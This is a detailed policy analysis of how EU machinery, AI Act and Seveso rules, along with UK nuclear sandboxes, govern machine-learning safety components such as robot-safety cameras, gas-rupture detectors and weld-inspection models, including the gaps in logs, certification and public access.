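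The same restriction is a problem for the worker who lost a finger. The log could show whether the camera detected a person and when it sent the stop signal, but the Regulation gives the worker no right to see it. The data will often be stored on factory equipment controlled by the worker's employer, who may be the other party in a compensation claim. After a year, the employer can delete the decision data without breaching the retention rule.

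The Regulation does not settle whether "exclusively" prevents other uses of the log. On a narrow interpretation, the word limits only the purpose for which the law requires the log, so a factory could still study it to find out why the camera failed, and a court could still order its disclosure under national law. On a stricter interpretation, even the factory's safety department could not use the log to prevent another accident. The narrow interpretation seems more sensible. The Regulation's confidentiality article preserves people's duties to provide information under criminal law, so the restriction should matter less to a prosecutor than to a worker suing for damages.

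The worker can also ask an authority to investigate. RISE, a Swedish research institute, advises manufacturers that the Swedish Work Environment Authority may ask to see the technical documentation during an inspection, and that a machine may have to be taken off the market if the inspection follows an accident. An authority that wants the decision data has to request it within the year and respect trade secrets and personal data, although the Regulation permits the disclosure of commercially confidential information in the public interest.

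Residents have even less access to the evidence. Robots inside a factory rarely endanger them, but the same rules cover autonomous machines that may work near a site boundary. Residents can read the declaration of conformity if the manufacturer publishes it online. They will learn from it that the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance, but not how often the machine fails to detect a person.

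### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

As the testing company Intertek (2025) points out, the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour". A model that continues to learn in the factory clearly has it. The camera's model weights change only when the manufacturer issues an update, so it is uncertain whether the camera counts as self-evolving.

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two possible readings. On the first, a model evolves when its developers train it, so all ML software counts. On the second, only software that keeps adapting after deployment counts. The paper calls on the EU to resolve the ambiguity. Two of its four authors work for ifm electronic, which makes industrial sensors and so has a direct interest in the answer.

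Some organisations that assess or advise manufacturers already support the wider reading. The Danish Technological Institute, whose certification body Dancert is a notified body for machinery, gives a working definition in *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*. The definition covers software that uses machine learning and operates on generalisations from data, whether it is trained before or during use. One of the institute's examples is a safety camera that detects people around robots. The institute sells type examinations and would benefit from a broad definition, but the law firm Gowling WLG also concludes that any machinery using ML for safety functions will need certification by a notified body. Intertek is more cautious in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, writing that pre-trained models may qualify if they show adaptive behaviour in operation.

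The Regulation's wording gives some support to both readings. Manufacturers must assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a product's behaviour during its lifecycle, which suggests change after sale. But section 1.2.1 requires control systems to prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes during a learning phase. A manufacturer would find this hard to meet with a safety camera that kept retraining itself, so the narrower reading would leave very few products in the category. The EU's criteria for its strictest list also include a lack of standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technology, and both apply to a frozen model. Although "self-evolving" is an odd description of a model that does not change, the wider reading therefore fits the purpose of the rules better.

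Under the wider reading, the camera belongs in Part A of Annex I, so an independent body must always assess it. Under the narrower reading, it belongs in Part B, which includes protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards. These are European standards whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, and a product that meets them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

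According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the industry association EUnited asked whether manufacturers of Part B products would be exempt from outside assessment if those standards were late. The Commission replied that this would not be legally possible. The frozen camera therefore needs a notified body on either reading, unless harmonised standards fully cover it.

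For now, the dispute matters more for the logs. If the camera is not self-evolving, its manufacturer does not have to provide the one-year record of safety decisions, and a notified body could approve a camera that keeps no such record. After an accident, an investigator would then know which software was on the camera but not what the camera detected that day.

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that could clarify the term. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page from a company that sells CE-marking software, the machinery expert group endorsed a chapter covering section 1.1.9 and the five-year log on 5 November 2026. In October, the editorial group had still not fully approved the text on AI safety functions. The guide will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

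### The transfer of July 2026

Until this summer, the camera was going to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. To avoid overlaps, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's Annex I to which few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk still does, as does a new article on real-world testing.

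The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including those on documentation and record-keeping, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

| When the camera reaches the market | What governs it |
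|---|---|
| Before 20 January 2027 | The 2006 Machinery Directive |
| From 20 January 2027 until the new AI requirements apply | The Machinery Regulation as it stands |
| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | The Machinery Regulation with the new AI requirements |

The middle period may last more than 18 months. During that time the manufacturer must provide the logs and documentation described above, and warn the authorities if it has reason to believe that the camera breaks the rules and endangers people. It does not yet have to meet the AI Act's more detailed requirements on training data. The same law also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in other products from August 2027 to August 2028, so the transfer itself did not cause this delay.

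If a manufacturer lawfully supplies a camera to a distributor before 20 January 2027, the distributor can still sell it after that date. A factory that buys one from old stock in 2028 could therefore receive a new camera without either of the logs in section 1.2.1. Its safety department should check when the camera first reached the market as well as when the factory bought it.

The transfer could also weaken outside assessment. Locherer and colleagues, writing before the transfer, describe an AI Act procedure that lets notified bodies access the data sets and the model and obtain additional evidence. The articles that the Commission must carry over do not include this procedure, and the Commission's new power covers health and safety requirements, not methods of assessment. A notified body can presumably still refuse to certify a camera if the evidence is too thin, but its position would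 be stronger if the law expressly entitled it to examine the training images.

Until machinery has its own harmonised standards or official specifications for high-risk AI, the camera will be presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements if it follows those adopted under the AI Act. This helps manufacturers only once such standards exist, and the EU cited their delay as a reason for postponing the AI Act's requirements.

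### What manufacturers and notified bodies still lack

According to Locherer and colleagues, notified bodies can assess the camera by examining a sample and its documentation while the manufacturer controls production, by assessing the manufacturer's whole quality system, or by examining every unit individually. None of these procedures specifies how much evidence is needed to show that a learned model is safe. The paper finds no concrete, systematic method that notified bodies accept for assessing components that use such models, although they have established methods for conventional software.

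Existing tests do not transfer well to learned models. One test for sensors that detect people uses a black cylinder as the target. This can work for a conventional optical sensor because engineers understand how it responds to a dark surface and can infer how it will respond to other objects. A learned model might recognise the cylinder but miss a kneeling worker. SMIRK's developers used a cylinder to represent objects that their system should ignore, so the test could fail a good detector of people and pass a bad one. Locherer and colleagues add that a model could memorise a published catalogue of tests.

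One suggestion is for certification authorities to create representative test data that manufacturers never see. This would prevent memorisation if the authority used fresh images for each new attempt. The authority would also need to know the conditions in each type of factory where the camera may operate. Other suggestions are for assessors to supervise development closely, or to approve a set of well-understood models and methods. Supervision would let them see how developers chose the data and handled failures, but it would require many hours from people who understand both machine learning and functional safety.

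The paper's main proposal is a safety case that an assessor can check quickly, with precise claims and evidence for each. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act requires a safety case. The proposal is reasonable, but the paper does not test it on a real component or with a notified body, and the errors in SMIRK's safety case were not quick or easy to find.

Locherer and colleagues also want manufacturers to monitor whether the claims in the safety case remain true during operation. For a system that detects people, they suggest an alarm if it misses someone in more than a set number of successive images, for example five. At 30 images per second, a person could walk about 27 centimetres during five images. The camera cannot detect its own misses, so a factory would need a second source of information, such as a laser scanner or a person reviewing the images. Locherer and colleagues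 acknowledge that such monitoring also needs equipment at the customer's site, which may not always be possible or desirable, and that smaller manufacturers may struggle with the cost.

When the Commission's expert group met in April 2025, notified bodies were still organising themselves and had set up a working group on AI safety functions. Ireland asked whether a manufacturer would need separate notified bodies for the machine and the AI, and the Commission had no definitive answer. The July 2026 transfer probably makes a second body unnecessary, but it does not give the first one the expertise it needs. The Danish Technological Institute describes itself as one of the few organisations in Europe approved to examine these components.

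Standards are behind schedule as well. The Commission's request for new machinery standards, adopted in January 2025, covers AI safety functions and sets a deadline of 20 January 2026 for the most urgent work. At the April meeting, the representative of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that this might be because few machines used it for safety. A 2024 court judgment also raised copyright questions that delayed the official listing of European standards based on ISO and IEC texts, including most of the general machinery standards. The TS 22440 series on AI and functional safety may therefore give engineers useful methods well before manufacturers can rely on it for a legal presumption of conformity.

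Work on protecting software is further along. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported in October 2026 that EN 50742, which covers section 1.1.9 and related parts of section 1.2.1, had reached its final vote. EVS's *prEN 50742:2025* (2025), the Estonian standards body's page on an earlier draft, includes in the scope any software and data that could influence the machine's safety. That should cover a model's weights.

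The standard requires logs that people can access and read, with instructions for interpreting them. If a manufacturer uses a binary format, it must document the format well enough for someone else to write a converter. An authority could then read a camera's log even if the manufacturer had gone out of business. If a machine cannot reasonably record interventions digitally, the standard requires physical evidence such as a seal. A broken seal shows that somebody may have opened the camera, but not what they changed.

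## What the EU AI Act requires, and what residents can see

Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery such as the robot camera, but it still applies to many other safety components. Suppose a town's gas supplier uses an ML model to monitor the pressure and flow in its pipes. When the model detects a ruptured main, it closes the valves on either side. Suppose also that a manufacturer builds a model into a pressure vessel for a chemical plant. The model shuts the process down when it predicts that the pressure is about to run out of control.

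Both models can be "high-risk", the Act's category for systems that need a full evidence file, but they get there by different routes.

| | Gas network model | Pressure vessel model |
|---|---|---|
| Why it can be high-risk | Annex III lists safety components used in supplying gas | Annex I lists the EU law on pressure equipment |
| Who assesses it before sale | The provider, meaning the company that puts it on the market | Usually a notified body |
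| When the duties begin | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Pressure Equipment Directive excludes the pipelines that carry gas between sites but covers standard equipment in pressure-reduction stations, so one gas network may contain models both in parts the directive covers and in parts it excludes.

The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, Annex III systems already in use before December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private gas company that installs its model in November 2027 could run it for many years without the file described below. Nobody has settled whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change.

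### When a model is a safety component

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) changed the Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The gas model and the vessel model both meet the first condition because their providers sell them to prevent accidents.

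The intended purpose is what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that a provider cannot avoid the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them.

The July law also excludes AI that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. A model that runs a gas company's compressors at the lowest electricity cost would normally be excluded, but not if it also looked for leaks, because it would then no longer be used solely for non-safety purposes.

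Under an exception, however, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently to save energy. It is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or a fire. AI that only schedules the heating is not, since the worst result is a cold house or a high bill. By the same reasoning, the compressor model is a safety component if an error could push the pressure above the safe limit and nothing else would prevent this.

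The exception mentions health and safety but omits property, which the definition includes. Read literally, it would not bring back within the definition an optimiser whose failure could wreck an unstaffed compressor station without hurting anyone.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission's guidelines on classification were due in February 2026. The draft came out in May, and consultation closed on 23 July. The compliance software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but none appeared to be out by early December. The final guidelines will not bind the courts. The draft predates the July amendment, but its explanation of a safety function is close to the new wording.

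The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the high-risk category for infrastructure narrowly. The AI must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and whoever classifies it should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The company using it must also be designated by its government under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. The same model is not high-risk if a small gas distributor without that designation uses it.

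A designated company does not have to tell its provider that it has been designated, so the provider may not know whether the company's model is high-risk. Residents may not know either. A court could reject the designation condition, because the Act borrows only the Directive's definition of critical infrastructure. That definition covers networks necessary for an essential service, whether or not a government has designated the company that runs them.

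The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of sample cases, has only one gas example, a tool that predicts when pipelines need maintenance. The Commission puts the tool outside the high-risk category because it does not directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently of it. Yet the draft guidelines count detecting worn parts as a safety function if skipping the maintenance could directly lead to harm.

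These positions are compatible only if the independent systems would prevent the accident that the tool failed to predict. A relief valve protects a pipe against excess pressure, but a pipe thinned by corrosion can burst at normal pressure. A gas company that relies on the Commission's example should therefore check that its other safeguards cover the failures the tool is meant to predict.

Two of the electricity examples are harder to reconcile, because one model could easily fit both. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on matters such as grid stability or shutdown, but not if it flags anomalies for a human operator to check.

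The draft also conflicts with the July law. Under the draft, infrastructure AI counts as a safety component only if it performs one of six safety functions. This would exclude the dangerous compressor model, which the law's new exception appears to include.

### What goes into the file

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must compile technical documentation. The table follows the list in *Annex IV* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, and suggests a document for each item.

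| Annex IV item | What would satisfy it for the gas model |
|---|---|
| 1. General description | A data sheet with the model version, the sensors it reads and the valves it can close; instructions for the control room |
| 2(a). Development steps | A development log that names any pre-trained model and how the provider modified it |
| 2(b). Design choices | A report explaining, for example, why the provider accepted more false alarms to miss fewer ruptures |
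| 2(c). Architecture | A diagram from sensor to valve, and the computing resources used for training and testing |
| 2(d). Data | A datasheet on which networks and years the readings came from, how staff labelled past leaks, and how they removed faulty readings |
| 2(e). Human oversight | An assessment of whether staff can understand an alarm and reverse a closure in time |
| 2(f). Changes planned in advance | A retraining plan with the tests that each new version must pass |
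| 2(g). Validation and testing | A description of the test data, the error measures, test logs, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed |
| 2(h). Cybersecurity | Protection for the sensor data, the model and the valve commands |
| 3. Performance and control | Expected accuracy, known limits, and foreseeable accidents such as cutting off a hospital |
| 4. Choice of measures | A note on why miss rate and detection time suit the task |
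| 5. Risk management | The hazard analysis, the measures taken and the remaining risks |
| 6. Changes by the provider | A version history |
| 7. Standards | The harmonised standards applied, or a detailed account of what the provider did instead |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A signed copy |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | The monitoring plan |

Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires much more than the general description that machinery law requires. It covers six of the ten records that would help an investigator explain a leak: the model version, the training data, the test data, the labelling rules, the test results and later changes. However, a provider can meet the data requirements by describing the data, so the file need not contain the readings themselves. The file also leaves out the gas company's decision to accept the model and any change the company makes to the alarm settings.

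Item 3 of Annex IV requires accuracy figures for the particular groups of people on whom the system will be used, plus an overall figure. This suits systems that assess people better than systems that monitor pipes. A gas provider might report that its model detects 98 per cent of ruptures without mentioning that it does worse on plastic pipes or on cold mornings when demand is high. A careful authority could use items 4 and 5 to ask for separate figures for these conditions. Annex IV does not set a minimum accuracy.

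The manufacturer of the pressure vessel must combine the AI and pressure-equipment documentation in a single file. The July law could reduce the manufacturer's duties, because it lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where product laws already give equal protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

Smaller firms may present the Annex IV information in a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up and notified bodies must accept. The July law extended this option to "small mid-cap" companies, which have fewer than 750 staff. The law still requires every element of Annex IV. But a firm with 40 employees could supply the model that detects ruptures in a whole city's gas pipes, and a missed rupture would do the same harm whatever the supplier's size. If the form leaves little room for test results, authorities will have to ask for them.

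A gas company can also become responsible for the file itself. If it buys the maintenance tool from the Commission's example and connects it to the shut-off valves, it changes the tool's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then give the company enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the model can fail, and allow technical access for testing. The supplier has no such duty if it clearly specified that the tool must not be turned into a high-risk system. A buyer that may want to expand a model's role should look for that clause before signing.

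### Logs and how long they last

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and supervise its daily operation. The Act lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It therefore does not expressly require the gas model's log to include the pressure readings, the model version or the engineer's response.

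| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, quality-management records and declaration of conformity | The provider | Ten years after the system reaches the market or enters service |
| Automatic logs | The provider and the gas company, each for the logs it controls | Six months, unless other law sets a different period |

The six-month retention period is half as long as the one for decision data from self-evolving machinery, and it may be too short for gas. Suppose in January 2029 the model attributes a slow fall in pressure to ordinary demand when the cause is a leak. Gas collects in a cellar and explodes in September. By then the gas company may have lawfully deleted the January log, unless national gas rules required it to keep the log longer.

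Storage cost is a poor reason to delete the sensor readings. If 2,000 sensors each send a 16-byte reading every ten seconds, a year of readings takes up about 100 GB, roughly as much as a year of the robot camera's outputs.

The ten-year period can also run out too early, because gas equipment often lasts for decades. If the model entered service in 2028 and is still running in 2040, the provider may have discarded the original file in 2038, unless a later version restarted the period. Under the Act, each EU country decides how authorities keep access to the file if the provider goes bankrupt.

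### Monitoring and incident reports

Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The gas company will hold most of these data, so the purchase contract should specify what it will send and how often. Residents can report ruptures and leaks that the model missed, which cannot be identified from its log alone. Gas suppliers add a strong smell to gas so that people notice leaks, and they record calls from the public. The provider could compare confirmed leaks from those calls with the model's outputs to get independent evidence of misses, though this evidence would mostly exclude leaks in places where nobody lives.

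Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident once it establishes a link between the incident and the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. For example, it cannot retrain the model after an explosion and then report the incident.

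A near miss does not count as a serious incident. If the model fails to detect a rupture but an engineer closes the valves by hand before anyone is hurt, the provider does not have to report the failure, although it should appear in the monitoring data. Near misses are far more common than explosions in most industries, and an authority would learn more from them about how reliable the model is.

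### Turning the Act into evidence that someone can check

The Act specifies which subjects the evidence must cover but seldom how good the evidence must be. Harmonised standards are supposed to specify that. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The published standard covers how a provider organises its work and does not set a limit on how many ruptures a model may miss.

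Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to technical documentation, developed from a trial with companies. The guide shows providers where to put each document in the Annex IV structure and includes a questionnaire for checking their own files. Its two worked examples are a system for promoting employees and one for granting aid, so a gas provider can use the guide to organise a file but will find no example of how to test a protective function.

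*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, by Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) at research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, is a more detailed attempt. It groups the Act's duties under 11 headings, splits each into smaller requirements, and matches these with checks drawn from standards, audit manuals and research. It classes each check as a control, which examines how people organise and document their work, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. It also states whether each check concerns the data, the model, the developers' processes or the final product.

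For the gas model, an assessor using this scheme would confirm that engineers can take control of the valves, that tampering shows up in the logs, and that a spare component can take over after a failure. All seven checks on human oversight are controls, so the assessor would learn that an engineer can override the model, but not how often engineers notice that it is wrong. The Japanese table of safety levels has the same weakness.

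The scheme has five tests and two controls for robustness and safety. Several of the tests check whether developers have tested the system under extreme conditions or simulated attacks, but none sets a pass mark, so an assessor could mark every item as met for a model that performed badly. The scheme is still useful for finding missing evidence. Buscemi and colleagues present it as a reference that others can adapt, not as a complete interpretation of the law.

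Companies have complained that the duties are too heavy, and IAPP reports that more than 110 EU businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. The European Union accepted part of this complaint in July, saying the burden was heavier than expected because standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. Late standards add work because, under Annex IV, a provider that cannot cite a harmonised standard has to describe its own solutions in detail.

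Others find the rules too vague. The European Union acknowledged that the old definition of a safety component was not clear enough for providers to apply. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the draft guidelines may cover more AI in regulated products than businesses had assumed. One reason is that the Commission would treat safety components as high-risk even where product law lets the manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards.

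The complaint about vagueness seems the stronger of the two for safety components. A competent provider would need most of the documents in the Annex IV table anyway to decide whether its model was fit to close a gas valve. But two honest providers could compile equally complete files, one for a model that misses one rupture in 1,000 and one for a model that misses one in 20, and neither would know from the Act whether its model was good enough. Postponing the duties by 16 months leaves that question open but gives the standards bodies time to answer it.

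### Who may read the file

National market surveillance authorities can obtain the technical documentation, logs and data sets, and, under stricter conditions, the source code. A notified body that assesses the pressure vessel also examines the technical documentation. It may get access to the training data and, if other means are not enough, to the trained model. The Act lets providers of infrastructure AI assess themselves, so nobody outside the provider has to read the gas model's technical documentation before the model is sold.

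The gas company's safety department is entitled to the instructions for use, which must include the expected accuracy and known risks. It has no general right to the underlying test reports, so it should ask for them in the contract, as the factory with the robot camera should.

Residents have no right to see any of the file, and the Act's tools for public scrutiny mostly exclude infrastructure. Providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database that the public can search. They register infrastructure systems only at national level, and the Act does not require the national registers to be public. Providers do not have to register the pressure vessel model.

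Article 27 requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, and to send the results to the authority. The Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A gas company does not need to do the assessment because the article exempts critical infrastructure. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions also excludes critical infrastructure, though it would hardly help here because the model makes decisions about valves rather than people.

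Authorities must also keep trade secrets and security-sensitive information confidential. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a public file listing the conditions in which the model misses ruptures could help someone sabotage the network. But a gas company could tell residents that software closes the valves, that engineers can override it, and who has checked it, without giving an attacker much help.

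Anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, but residents are unlikely to complain if they do not know that the model exists.

### What people near hazardous sites can see

People who live near large stores of dangerous substances have much stronger rights under the Seveso III Directive of 2012, named after an Italian town near a chemical plant that released dioxin in 1976. The Directive covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance, and has stricter rules for "upper-tier" sites, which hold larger quantities. For natural gas, the threshold is 50 tonnes for the Directive to apply and 200 tonnes for the upper tier.

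The Directive excludes pipelines outside such sites, so a family living above a gas main can't use these rights, even if the same company runs a large gas store whose neighbours can. The rights can help residents with the vessel model if the chemical plant is large enough, but not with the model used to protect the town's network.

| What residents can see or do | Which sites | Whether an ML component would appear |
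|---|---|---|
| Read what the site does, which dangerous substances it holds, how to respond to an alarm, and when inspectors last visited | All | Almost certainly not |
| Read a summary of the main accident scenarios and the measures to control them | Upper tier | Only if the operator chose to mention it |
| Request the safety report | Upper tier | Probably, if the model is part of the safety equipment, but perhaps not as ML |
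| Comment on plans for new sites and certain major modifications | All | Only if the plans describe it |
| Comment on the emergency plan for the area outside the site | Upper tier | Unlikely |

The first two kinds of information must be permanently available to the public, including online. Upper-tier sites must also make sure that people who could be affected by a major accident regularly receive clear safety information without having to ask.

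The safety report is the most likely place to find the vessel model, because it must describe the equipment used to keep the installation safe. The Directive was written before ML components were common in plants and does not require operators to identify them, so an operator could accurately describe the model as "automatic overpressure protection". The report must also explain how the site manages safety, including ageing equipment and corrosion, so a model that inspects pipes could appear there. Authorities may withhold confidential parts and release a non-technical summary instead.

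Residents would rarely get a chance to comment when an existing plant adds a model. The Directive requires consultation on modifications that matter for land-use planning, such as those that could increase the danger to nearby homes. New software rarely looks like such a change, even if the plant uses it to replace human inspectors.

The safety report can also become outdated as the model changes. Operators must review it at least every five years, and sooner if new facts or technical knowledge justify it. A plant that retrains its model every three months would put 20 versions into service in that time. A resident who wants to know about the model would have to request the report, work out which equipment protects the vessel, and then ask the operator whether any of it uses machine learning and who has tested the version now running.

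## What nuclear and aviation regulators say they will accept

EU law lists the subjects an evidence file must cover but rarely specifies how good the evidence must be. Britain's nuclear regulators and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have tried to work out what evidence would convince them, before companies apply for approval. The nuclear regulators ask for a persuasive safety argument, while EASA is drawing up a detailed list of objectives and records.

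### Two trial safety cases

UK nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves companies to choose how to meet them. A company must show that its risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", and regulators often judge this against recognised good practice, but little exists for AI. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency therefore set up regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies examine a realistic proposal together without deciding whether to approve it. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) describes the pilot as the world's first use of a sandbox in nuclear regulation.

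Participants examined two proposals. In one, AI would help inspect plant components for defects. In the other, it would guide robot arms handling highly radioactive material in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet that workers normally reach into through built-in gloves. The consultancy Adelard wrote outline safety cases, which had to support three claims: that the requirements are good enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will keep meeting them. Participants discussed what evidence a company would need for each claim but did not test a working system.

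According to ONR and the Environment Agency's final report on the pilot, *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, participants did not think anyone could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component. Earlier attempts to assign AI a safety integrity level (SIL) had failed. Where a failure could have serious consequences, participants advised engineers to assume that the AI component always fails.

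Suppose the AI lets a robot arm hit the glovebox wall once in 1,000 movements, and one hit in 1,000 breaks the wall. Multiplying the two gives one breach in a million movements, but if engineers have to assume that the arm hits the wall every time, they can claim only one in 1,000. For a robot working on its own, participants therefore proposed replacing the glovebox with a container that could withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault. The company would then have to prove the container's strength, which engineers already know how to do.

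The inspection model has no such simple backup, because the component it inspects may itself be what keeps radioactive material in. Human inspectors detect about 90 per cent of defects. The AI could advise them or, like the Japanese pipe model, select the parts that nobody needs to inspect. Participants preferred to start by using it for advice on equipment that does not affect safety. ONR thought a company would struggle to use ML as the main argument that the components most important to safety are sound, although ML could help engineers judge how cautious their existing safety margins are.

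The pilot also produced advice on data and equipment. A company that moves a model to a new task should assume that the old training data are inadequate unless it can show otherwise. Conventional equipment should detect a failed camera or lamp, because it would be hard to train the AI to do so. The company may also have to test the model on site instead of at the factory, in the light and temperature the model will encounter in use.

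Participants wanted operators to distrust the AI at first, but expected that operators might eventually have to justify overruling it. If operators have to explain only their disagreements with the AI, they have a reason to agree with it. A log of both agreements and disagreements would at least show how often operators overrule the AI and how often they are right.

### Welds, sludge and mixed waste

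The second sandbox, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026, was more specific. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes tasks proposed by four companies, including Rolls-Royce Submarines and Sellafield. All the models learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after training.

| Task | What the AI does | Target or result so far | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting welds | One model finds defects in radiographs, and another decides which need action | Detect 90% of defects that need action, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews the films with such defects and a sample of the rest |
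| Storing sludge | Estimates how runny sludge is from video of falling drops, and advises how far to fill a container | At least two of every three drops correct | Qualified staff decide |
| Sorting waste | Identifies particular items by sight | Detects about 80% | A gamma detector checks the items the AI identifies |

The weld target is the current industry standard. By the formula used earlier for the plant guideline, a company could meet it by testing its models on 29 defective welds without a miss. But the models have to find several kinds of defect, including pores, wormholes and places where the metal has not fused. If all 29 examples were pores, the test would give little evidence about the other two. Testing each of the three to the same standard would take at least 87 examples, which may be hard to find because good manufacturing produces few defects. ONR suggests that companies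 consider early whether synthetic images or data from other uses would be suitable.

The target also has to apply to the two models together. If the first finds 90 per cent of the defects that need action, the second grades 90 per cent of those correctly, and their errors are unrelated, the pair catches only 81 per cent.

The training and test sets contain no images of normal welds. A model that marked every weld as defective would detect every defect in this test, so the test does not measure how many normal welds the system would send to the radiographer. The companies estimate that the system could save about £20 million on a typical new power station, but much of that saving probably depends on the number of false alarms. ONR mentions the missing images but does not discuss this problem.

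The radiographer's sample is a weak check on missed defects. Suppose a project produces 10,000 radiographs, 200 of which show defects that need action, and the system misses 20 of those. If the radiographer reviews a random 5 per cent of the films that the system cleared, the sample will contain one missed defect on average, but there is a 36 per cent chance that it will contain none.

The sludge target is unclear because it could mean two correct drops out of three on average or at least two in every set. If the model is right about two thirds of individual drops, and its errors are independent, it will get at least two right in only 74 per cent of sets of three. The company has to say which it wants. The company had not yet built its training data, which it would probably make by dropping materials with known properties on a test rig.

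The waste project's evidence falls furthest short of its aim. In the existing process, people inspect the waste and use gamma checks, and no waste is put in the wrong category. The company wants to keep that record while sorting faster, but its model detects only about 80 per cent of the items. As ONR describes the design, the gamma detector checks the items that the AI identifies. Like SMIRK's monitor, it could correct a false detection but not a missed item. The design can be safe only if something else catches the missed items or missing them does no harm.

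### What the nuclear regulators concluded

ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with its existing rules. It helped that the models perform a single task and do not learn after training, which makes their results easier for people to check than those of a general-purpose AI. It also helped that, in some proposals, the AI played a small enough part that other steps could partly make up for its errors.

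ONR still wanted more from companies. Companies that buy a model need enough expertise to understand how it can fail, and the nuclear industry has little of it. Suppliers may cite intellectual property when a customer asks for evidence, so ONR advises companies to agree early on access to it. The company that runs the site remains legally responsible whatever its contract with the supplier. It also has to compare AI with the alternatives, although there is little operating data to support this.

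ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as evidence accumulates. A company that uses a model to sort waste could at first have people check every item and record each time they disagree with the model. It would have to finish collecting this evidence before reducing the checks, because afterwards it would no longer see all the misses.

Neither sandbox led to a decision on a working system. ONR (2026) stressed that its findings are not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team will make any future decision. This separation matters because regulators who have helped improve a proposal may find it harder to reject. ONR plans to review progress with the companies in early 2027. It knew of few examples of AI operating in nuclear installations, especially in support of safety functions.

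After the pilot, ONR commissioned research on the safety of AI and a route map for regulating it, which Adelard helped to prepare. According to ONR's summary of the research, nobody has yet found a suitable way to assure the safety of AI where its failure would have significant consequences. But companies could use AI successfully in a wide range of nuclear applications if they combined it with other technology. ONR now sees signs that good system design may be enough to show that some applications are safe.

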